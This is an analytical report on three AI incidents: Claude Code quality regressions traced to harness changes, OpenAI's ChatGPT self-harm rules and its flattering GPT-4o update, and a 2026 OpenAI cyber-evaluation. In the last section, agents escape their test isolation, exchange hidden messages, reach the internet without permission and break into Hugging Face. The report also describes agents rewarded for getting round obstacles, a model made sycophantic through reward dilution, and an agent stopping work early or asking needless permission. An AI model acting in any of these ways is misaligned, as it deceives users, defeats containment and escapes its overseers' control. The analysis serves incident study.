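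When a coding agent gets worse, people commonly blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of another coding agent, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks. Later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls, but did not solve a significantly larger share of the tasks. The changes the researchers linked to lower quality had all passed the project's automated checks. Changes to how the harness manages the conversation were among the most likely to coincide with a drop in quality, and Claude Code's caching error arose in that same part of the harness. With only 50 tasks per release, though, the study could easily miss small gains or losses.

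Anthropic may have had its own leading indicator. Claude Code contained a simple detector for frustrated language, which one developer described to Scientific American as a way to see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Anthropic does not say in its April report whether that measure changed.

### Notices in place of a reversal

Before reversing the lower effort setting, Anthropic spent weeks making it easier to see. The program began displaying the effort level on 5 March. On 10 March, Anthropic replaced a permanent icon with a brief notification and new symbols. It also added startup notices and a selector for changing the level, and brought back the keyword "ultrathink" for requesting more reasoning.

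These were stacked fixes, since each made users more aware of the default without changing it. The display of 5 March came so soon that it was probably part of the original plan, not a response to complaints. Most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied, missed the notices, or not connected the setting with their results. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had not noticed the change until output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work as a result.

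From 26 March, Anthropic could no longer judge the notices by the number of complaints, because the caching error was also causing complaints. On 4 April the company added another notice that told Pro subscribers returning after a long break roughly how much uncached text their next request would send. While the error was active, later requests in the session also missed the cache, so a subscriber who saw the notice could have mistaken abnormally fast use of their allowance for normal use.

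### The analysis of session logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint on 2 April (the date given by vibecodehq) with a long statistical analysis attached. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude had written it from this one engineer's logs of work on four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The logs covered 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

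The main finding was that Claude had stopped reading code carefully before changing it. It read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The weekly figures can be used to compare the decline with the known changes.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code that week |
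|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model starts choosing how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching error begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before 4 March, so the three changes Anthropic identified cannot explain it. The largest drop came even before the change of 9 February. The first week has only three days of data, and the ratio probably depends a good deal on what the engineer was working on.

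The engineer also changed how he worked. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more, across ten projects, from early March. The early period also has far fewer edits. The published percentages imply about 1,200 before 13 February and about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March.

The engineer had also written a script that stepped in when Claude tried to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for needless permission. It stepped in 173 times after 8 March and never before. He wrote it because of this behaviour, though, and added each phrase it searched for after a specific incident. The earlier zero is therefore partly a result of how he built the script, which makes the contrast weaker evidence of a change than it looks.

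The analysis attributed the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which took effect in stages between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that this affected only the display, and that hidden reasoning might have skewed the analysis. His reply only partly answers the analysis, which had also estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. Where both were available, the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the true length. By this estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by 67% in late February, before Anthropic hid any of it.

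For that earlier drop, Cherny pointed to two changes, the medium default and "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. Adaptive thinking became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, one day after the analysis's baseline period ended. It is the better candidate for a drop in February, but shorter reasoning is not necessarily worse, and Cherny said the new method tended to work better. One reader who replied to a later comment by bcherny took him to be acknowledging that adaptive thinking sometimes allowed too little reasoning. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking as a cause in April.

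Anthropic also did not confirm that quality had fallen in February, that hiding the reasoning did any harm, or that it rationed reasoning when its servers were busy, as the analysis suggested. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. The logs are good evidence that one engineer's results got worse, but much weaker evidence about the cause. Laurenzo said every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. The analysis probably misattributed the decline to the most visible change, but users were right that something was wrong.

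### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error far more common, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. Undoing that change alone would have left the original error in place.

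Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The last fault appeared after engineers removed a safeguard. In December 2024 they had found that the software for choosing each next word sometimes dropped the most likely one, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the root cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and that bug then began to affect answers. Removing the workaround was sensible given what the engineers knew. A record of why they had added it would not have warned them, because they had never known that it also hid the compiler bug.

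Diagnosis was slow for reasons that came up again in 2026. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating user reports.

More sensitive tests might have caught the length limit, since a broader set later did. They would have mattered less for the effort setting, because Anthropic's tests had already shown a small loss and the company had accepted it. Continuous testing could have missed the caching error. Claude's API was working normally throughout, so the tests would have had to run through the public version of Claude Code and leave sessions idle for an hour. Better tools for investigating reports could have shortened the search,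 and Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it find the faults in both years. The company does not say in its 2026 account how far it had carried out its 2025 promises. The time from the first fault to a public explanation was 43 days in 2025 and 50 days in 2026.

### Which remedies fit which fault

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a longer list of measures. The table gives a judgement of whether each would have caught the three problems.

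| Remedy | Lower effort | Caching error | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff use the public version | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Automated code review sees more of the surrounding code | No | Probably | No |
| Broad tests on each model for every system prompt change | No | No | Probably |
| Easier auditing of prompt changes | No | No | Possibly |
| Guidance to apply model-specific changes only to that model | No | No | Only for older models |
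| Soak periods, broader tests and gradual release for changes that may reduce intelligence | Probably | Only if engineers saw the risk | Probably |

Having more staff use the public version would remove one of the two reasons the caching error was hard to find, which was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other reason would remain, because the display change also hid the error in most command-line sessions of the public version. These staff would also have had medium effort by default, but they could easily have turned it up.

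The evidence for better code review is more direct. Anthropic had its models review the faulty code again, with access to the other code it depended on. Opus 4.7 found the caching error and Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew this code contained a bug. It does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code, and engineers start to ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

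Testing every change to the system prompt is a remedy well suited to the problem the length limit caused. Anthropic will also continue to remove lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. The tests have to be large, because a 3% drop is easy to mistake for chance. Restricting the limit to Opus 4.7 would have protected people using older models, but Opus 4.7's score fell just as much. Anthropic put the guidance to restrict model-specific changes in a file of instructions for its coding agent, which is a weaker control than a check that blocks the change.

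Gradual release is the remedy most likely to have prevented the confusion. If Anthropic had given medium effort to a random half of users for two weeks, it could have compared the two groups' complaints to separate the setting's effect from that of any other fault. A soak period of a few days would also have included many sessions left idle for more than an hour.

However, Anthropic promises this treatment only for changes that could reduce intelligence. Its engineers saw the caching change as an efficiency improvement, so they might well have exempted it. A safer rule would cover any change to what the model receives, but it would slow development considerably because releases happen on most working days.

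Anthropic also opened an account on the social network X to explain product decisions. The account could help customers match a problem to a change, but it would not catch a fault. Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at a software consultancy, told LeadDev for *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that during an incident, developers most want to hear that the company is investigating, even before it knows the cause.

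Medium effort is the default again in Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort on coding and office work. People who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 got a stronger model along with the lower setting, whereas users in March got less reasoning from the same model.

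## ChatGPT's rules on self-harm and its flattering update, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic could give exact dates for its three changes because each one altered the Claude Code program itself. Written rules for a model's behaviour are harder to connect to what a product does. OpenAI revised ChatGPT's rules on self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had used ChatGPT for months, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that the revisions removed a protection he needed, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thirteen days after he died, OpenAI began releasing a separate update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days.

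### Three versions of the rules

OpenAI's early guidelines for ChatGPT date from July 2022, and the company updated them that December, shortly after the chatbot's launch (Fortune, 2023). They required a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raines in October 2025, reproduces the passage.

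Under the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In conversations about mental health, it should give people room "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It "should not change or quit the conversation".

In the revision of 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm but moved it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". The rule on dangerous information, which had been beside the ban, became part of a category called disallowed content. OpenAI also made the advice on mental health longer and firmer, and the chatbot should now "never" change or quit the conversation.

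| Version | Requests for harmful content | A user in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022, updated that December | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Not mentioned in the passage the lawyers reproduce |
| May 2024 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm | Listen, offer crisis resources, do not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Same ban, under a new heading | Same advice in more detail, with "never" change or quit the conversation |

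The move was less important than it looks. In both versions of the Model Spec, the ban had the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models could override it. In an example from the 2025 version, the chatbot declines a request for instructions, expresses concern and gives a crisis line. The rule on disallowed content also still covered detailed steps for activities that could harm people, which arguably includes self-harm.

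The wording did become narrower in one respect. The 2022 passage also banned content that depicts self-harm, which could include a short story, whereas the later ban covers only encouraging or enabling it. That could matter when someone presents a dangerous request as fiction.

### The Raine family's claim

Edelson PC argues that the 2022 guidelines made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide. It says OpenAI dropped that protection in May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, because refusals cut conversations short and the company wanted people to keep using the product. It also says OpenAI weakened protection again in February 2025 by leaving self-harm off the list of disallowed content.

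The first step depends on a broad reading of the 2022 passage, which concerns requests for content, because a person who writes that they want to die has not requested any. The lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025), also overstates the February change. It says OpenAI downgraded the ban on encouragement to advice about taking care, but the ban is still in the text. In the full complaint, the lawyers acknowledge this and argue more convincingly that the ban could not work while ChatGPT also had to keep talking.

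OpenAI's motive is also in dispute. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the February revision as a commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails still in place. Ostrovsky (2025) reported for TIME that the family's lawyers say their amended complaint changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The lawyers therefore have a reason to look for intent.

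The lawyers support their account with figures on Adam's use. According to *News Alert*, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6% contained language about self-harm. By March he had 200 a day, 11% with such language, and by April he had 300 a day, 17% with such language. These numbers rose steeply after the February revision, but a worsening crisis could have produced the same rise under any rules. Edelson PC also says the chatbot first gave detailed answers about suicide methods in January, before the revision. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so his records include no regular use from before the May 2024 change for comparison.

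OpenAI denied the allegations. It argued that if anything could be called a cause, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT was at least part of it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which quotes the company's answer from an NBC News report. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. That may be true, but it doesn't settle much, because a chatbot that recommends a crisis line can still give harmful answers in other replies.

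The courts had not resolved these questions by late 2026. A California state court had combined a related suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut with a dozen other cases against OpenAI, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That suit began in the same San Francisco court as the Raines' suit. Around the start of December, families were still litigating in San Francisco over whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

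### Was it a loosening at all?

An abrupt refusal may harm a person in crisis. Someone who admits to thinking about suicide and receives only "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and tell nobody else. OpenAI's February 2025 rules include a similar reply as an example of what to avoid, with the chatbot saying it is uncomfortable and changing the subject. On this view, the Model Spec added a control by instructing the chatbot to offer crisis resources, which the 2022 passage did not do.

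Some clinicians want a chatbot to refer people to human help much sooner. Edelson PC quotes an open letter of September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended an immediate message whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The message would explain that the chatbot is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. OpenAI's February rules list a fairly similar reply as a violation, in which the chatbot says it is not a therapist, recommends finding one and gives a crisis line.

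OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 other clinicians helped develop supportive answers by writing model answers, rating replies or giving advice. Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Neither the letter nor these ratings compare outcomes for people who met a refusal with outcomes for people who received a supportive answer, so the choice between the two approaches rests, for now, on professional judgement.

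The approaches also overlap, because a chatbot can refuse to give instructions, direct the person to a crisis line and still be available to talk. The weakest part of the February wording is "never", which leaves no exception for a conversation that has become harmful.

The date when ChatGPT's behaviour changed is also uncertain. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its form at that time, though parts came from documents it had used in training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that the company had trained its models to give supportive, empathic replies since early 2023. If so, the May 2024 Model Spec mostly recorded an existing practice. But OpenAI published the 2025 statement on 26 August, the day the Raines first sued, and included no test results from 2023.

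Adam died 58 days after the February revision, 11 months after the first Model Spec and more than two years after the training that OpenAI describes.

### The update that flattered users

The flattering update is much better documented, because OpenAI explained it twice. Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

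The cause was in the last stage of training, where a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and compliance with the Model Spec. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

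That primary signal was a control, and OpenAI loosened it by dilution. An example with invented scores shows how a modest change in weight can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If *w* is the weight on users' ratings, the total scores are

honest = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

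The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. At a weight of 30% it scores 7.1 against 6.9, and at 40% it scores 6.8 against 7.2. An engineer who tested several small changes separately could find that none crossed the threshold, although together they did.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked fine, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet turned any of that work into a test that a model must pass before release.

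Managers acted on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the quantitative results are good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

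Adam Raine died before this update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. Edelson PC nevertheless quotes OpenAI's first explanation, about "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers, as though it described the version of GPT-4o that he used, when OpenAI was writing about the late April update. OpenAI's remark that it had long discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o is better evidence that the problem existed earlier, but it does not show how serious the problem was.

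### What the rollback left in place

The rollback was fast because millions of people could notice the flattery in their first few exchanges. Other faults appear only after weeks of use by a small number of people. Like Anthropic's withdrawal of its length limit after four days, the rollback dealt with one recent fault. It returned users to an earlier GPT-4o and did not change the rules on self-harm.

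It also did not fix a weakness that OpenAI described publicly four months later. The company wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI also said that its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous content, sometimes rated that content as less serious than it was.

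The Raines allege this pattern, and it makes their argument about the Model Spec stronger than a comparison of the texts would suggest. A rule against ending the conversation may be sound if the other safeguards work, but it keeps a person talking for longer, and the safeguards are least reliable in long conversations. If the rule and the weakened safeguards interacted this way in Adam's case, neither fault alone would explain what happened. This is an inference, and checking it would require his full chat records and tests of the model he used.

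The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, cite a safety report on the later model GPT-5 as further evidence. They read it as showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They do not show that the two tests were otherwise equally hard, so conversation length may explain only part of the gap.

Even a model that never got worse during a conversation would be riskier for a heavy user. If each reply to a worrying message follows the rules with probability *q*, and the replies are independent, the chance that *n* replies all do so is qⁿ. The lawyers count 377 of Adam's messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm. For that many replies,

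0.99³⁷⁷ ≈ 0.02 and 0.999³⁷⁷ ≈ 0.69

A model that handles 99% of such messages correctly would therefore have only a 2% chance of handling all of them correctly. At 99.9%, the chance would still be only 69%. Real replies are not independent, since one bad answer probably makes another more likely later in the same conversation, but a good score on single messages is still weak evidence of safety over months of use.

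OpenAI has since added many safeguards, including parental controls, reminders to take a break and the transfer of sensitive conversations to safer models. It revised the Model Spec in October 2025 to put more emphasis on indirect signs of suicide risk, and in December it added principles for users under 18. Shortly before these revisions, Edelson PC complained that OpenAI's measures did not reverse its basic choice, because the company had not restored the refusal rule. The safeguards are layered fixes for an old mistake only if the refusal rule protected people better, which nobody has shown.

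OpenAI tested at least some of the new measures. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported results on risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI had begun creating "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to a later one for a limited period. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. In single long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the wider set of updates improved safe responses by 50%.

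OpenAI gave no starting level for either figure. If the second means that the share of safe answers rose by half, that share cannot have been above 67% beforehand, or the result would exceed 100%. The May 2026 test would then have been much harder than the October test on which the models scored over 95%. Both sets of results suggest progress, but they cannot be combined into one trend, and OpenAI designed and ran both tests itself.

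### Why the cause is hard to establish

The public record covers the rules far better than it covers their effects.

| Subject | Documented | Alleged | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on self-harm | The wording changed in May 2024 and February 2025 | OpenAI changed it to keep people talking | The new wording changed the answers Adam received |
| Long conversations | OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken | OpenAI knew this earlier and concealed it | Weakened safeguards explain the harmful answers |
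| Adam's use of ChatGPT | He used it before his death, which neither side disputes | The share of his chats with self-harm language rose tenfold between January and April 2025 | The February revision caused the rise |

To test the inferences, a researcher would first have to find out which model Adam was using at each point. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The Model Spec's dates do not show which version of the rules shaped each update, so a change in the chatbot's answers could have come from new rules, new training data or a new reward signal.

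In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users the company had reported that spring. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. This also makes it hard to detect whether a new rule has raised or lowered the risk.

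Most of these people were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some would have come to harm without it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has estimated that 1,500 people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT before ending their lives, according to *News Alert*. Even if correct, that figure does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed, or how many other people it persuaded to get help. If a change in the rules led to 5% more such deaths, about 75 more people would die each week, across many countries. Coroners would have no reason to connect the deaths unless somebody read the chat records.

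Individual histories are hard to interpret for a related reason. A person whose condition is getting worse may use a chatbot more, and using it more may worsen the condition. Both can happen at once, and the chat records would look much the same whichever came first. The records also leave out most of what was happening in the person's life, such as trouble at school or a bereavement.

Most of what the public learns comes from families who search a phone or computer, find the conversations and hire a lawyer. The Raines sued four and a half months after their son's death. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, and his parents' suit became public about six months later, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that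 the company alerted nobody. By then OpenAI had made its October 2025 improvements but had not yet announced its safety summaries.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, joining the families who had already sued. Oregon followed on 17 November with a $2 billion suit over child safety (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). Publicity about early cases leads other families to check old conversations, so the number of suits can grow even if ChatGPT is not becoming more dangerous. Lawsuits also leave out anyone whom a supportive answer helped. But they may force OpenAI to produce training records and internal test results, which could show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

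## OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026: reduced safeguards and warnings read separately

A company can also loosen its controls only inside its own laboratory, expecting any failure to stay there. OpenAI did this when it tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AI agents in these tests escaped their isolated test environment and, without being told to, reached other companies' systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks but had not seen how serious they were. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

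### Why the tests ran without the usual safeguards

OpenAI's internal tests lacked three protections used in its public products: classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, a system prompt with instructions to stay within bounds, and, in the coding agent Codex, a second model that can review risky actions.

OpenAI has a strong reason to leave out the classifiers, because before a release it needs to know what a model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. With the classifiers on, the test would mostly measure the classifiers, and OpenAI might underestimate the model and give the released product too little protection. Anthropic tests its models in the same way and calls the practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

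The argument is weaker for monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. A monitor that only alerts staff need not change a model's score, and OpenAI gives no measurement reason for leaving monitoring out. It calls the omission a gap in coverage, so part of the loosening went further than its purpose required.

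The missing instructions may also have contributed to the incident. In an evaluation that OpenAI designed afterward, ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI does not report whether the harness and prompt would also have lowered the models' scores on the legitimate tasks.

OpenAI has not published when it first decided to run such tests without product safeguards, or whether anybody later reviewed that decision. So the lag between loosening the safeguards and the failure is unknown, unlike in the Knight Capital and Google Cloud cases. The public dates cover only a shorter interval of 68 days, from the first known message between agents on 12 May to the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to the intrusion.

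### How the same exemption became riskier

Without the product safeguards, safety depended almost entirely on isolation. OpenAI had designed the isolation for the threat as it then understood it, and had left agents some access to a shared internal service that supplied software. The models changed while the isolation stayed much the same, which loosened the controls a second time without requiring a decision.

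One change was persistence. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the intrusion, a research prototype it never meant to release, to be highly persistent. On the main cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents rarely gave up on them. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

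(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that models had sometimes been rewarded for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour had increased during one of the prototype's training runs.

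The other change was cooperation. An invented example shows why it matters so much. Suppose 1,000 agents work separately and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of the test environment. On average, one gets out. If the agents can share what they find, a single success lets out all of them, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The average number of agents that get out rises from 1 to about 630, although no agent has become more skilled. A safety test that runs one agent at a time would not detect the difference. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a review by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the actual incident and 700 of them took part in the attack.

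### Ten weeks of separate warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on the shared service | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team | Not published |
| 27 June | A security tool detects unusual network activity | On-call staff, who trace it to a cybersecurity test | They advise that the test need not stop |
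| 4–6 July | The shared service fails under heavy use by agents | Incident responders | They take it offline, repair it and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start exchanging messages again | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which discloses an intrusion on 16 July | OpenAI asks on 17 July, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
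| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | They begin stopping the tests within six hours and find the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The people who handled the July outage were right to treat it as a security fault. They found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the service, and traced this to a flaw in the software. They removed the credentials that agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to the supplier. These were sensible repairs for a compromised server, and they seemed to justify restarting the tests.

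They did not ask why agents kept working around their restrictions. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in late May. The failure was not only between teams, because the on-call staff who investigated the 27 June alert had also found agents using the service to exchange messages, eight days before OpenAI opened its July security incident. The company does not explain why this finding failed to reach the people leading the response. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits the case, since each group had part of the information and nobody appears to have hidden any.

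Each warning also had a less worrying explanation. Models often find unintended shortcuts in training, and OpenAI says it has corrected the vast majority of those it has observed. A test of hacking ability will produce activity that looks like hacking, which may be why the on-call staff let it continue. An overloaded service can fail for many ordinary reasons. Together, though, the warnings suggested that the isolation was failing repeatedly, and the tests were acceptable without other safeguards only if they were isolated.

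### What the rebuild removed and what it left

Rebuilding the service had the side effect of clearing the agents' messages, the most visible sign of the problem, though no one had decided that the problem was over. OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage, so investigators could still read the messages, but anyone who looked at the live system would not have seen them.

The behaviour did not depend on the old messages. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the service, and the rebuild did not change the model. It still faced tasks that no model had solved, with a lot of time to work on them. Within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again, and later on 8 July they found a new way to leave messages.

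The repair had some effect, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Agents probably made those attempts, which would mean they were still trying to get out. An engineer who saw the failures could have taken them only as proof that the repair worked. OpenAI does not say whether anybody looked at the failures.

After OpenAI repaired one flaw, agents got out through another because the pressure on them had not changed, as Rasmussen's model would predict. OpenAI could have reduced that pressure by removing the unsolved tasks, shortening the time agents had, or keeping the tests off until it understood the behaviour. Any of these would have made the tests less informative or delayed the results.

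### Was this an incubation period?

In *Deviant Machines*, the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) argue that the seven weeks between the first message and the July outage were what Turner called an incubation period, when warnings accumulate and people misread them. They link this to the decisions not to escalate the signals of late May and to resume testing after a partial repair. Their remedies include authority to stop work within a set time, rules for passing on weak signals, and the same safeguards in tests as in products.

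The comparison is useful, but it probably ends the incubation period too early. OpenAI resumed testing three days after the July outage with its mistaken beliefs largely intact. Turner's precipitating event would have exposed those beliefs, so the outage was more like one of Turner's decoys. On this reading, the incubation period lasted until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message.

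Hindsight is a more basic difficulty, because almost any earlier oddity can look like a warning to an investigator who knows the outcome. Lemieux and Abouzeid selected incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and have no comparison cases in which similar signals led to nothing. They claim only that the events fit the pattern Turner described. They leave open whether OpenAI had come to accept such deviations as normal, because one episode cannot show repeated acceptance.

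One test of a signal is whether it would have looked like a warning to someone who did not know about July. The message of 12 May fails this test, since investigators identified it afterwards. Its date is also a somewhat arbitrary starting point. The interval is 90 days if counted from 20 April, when agents first left a file on the service, and about eight weeks if counted from late May, when anyone is first known to have noticed anything.

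The late May observation is a better candidate. Internet access without permission broke a stated rule, and anyone who had read the safety case for these tests would have seen why that mattered. But the observation came from training work, and the team may not have known that the cybersecurity tests relied on the same service. Some escapes also seemed to have little effect. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated project wrote data to an outside platform, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed.

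The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticise without hindsight, because staff had already connected the activity with a running test of hacking ability. Suppose that pausing such a test for a day costs $50,000, that an intrusion costs $20 million, and that a pause would prevent it. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an intrusion is above

50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.25%

That is one alert in 400. These figures are invented, but they show that responders could have expected a false alarm and still had good reason to pause. But a team that receives hundreds of similar alerts a week could not stop work for all of them. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts or the reasons staff gave, so outsiders can judge the decision only roughly.

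The administrator-level compromise in early July was also serious on its own, and the responders treated it that way. Their mistake was restarting before they understood what the agents had been doing, but they would have needed the earlier observations to recognize that mistake at the time.

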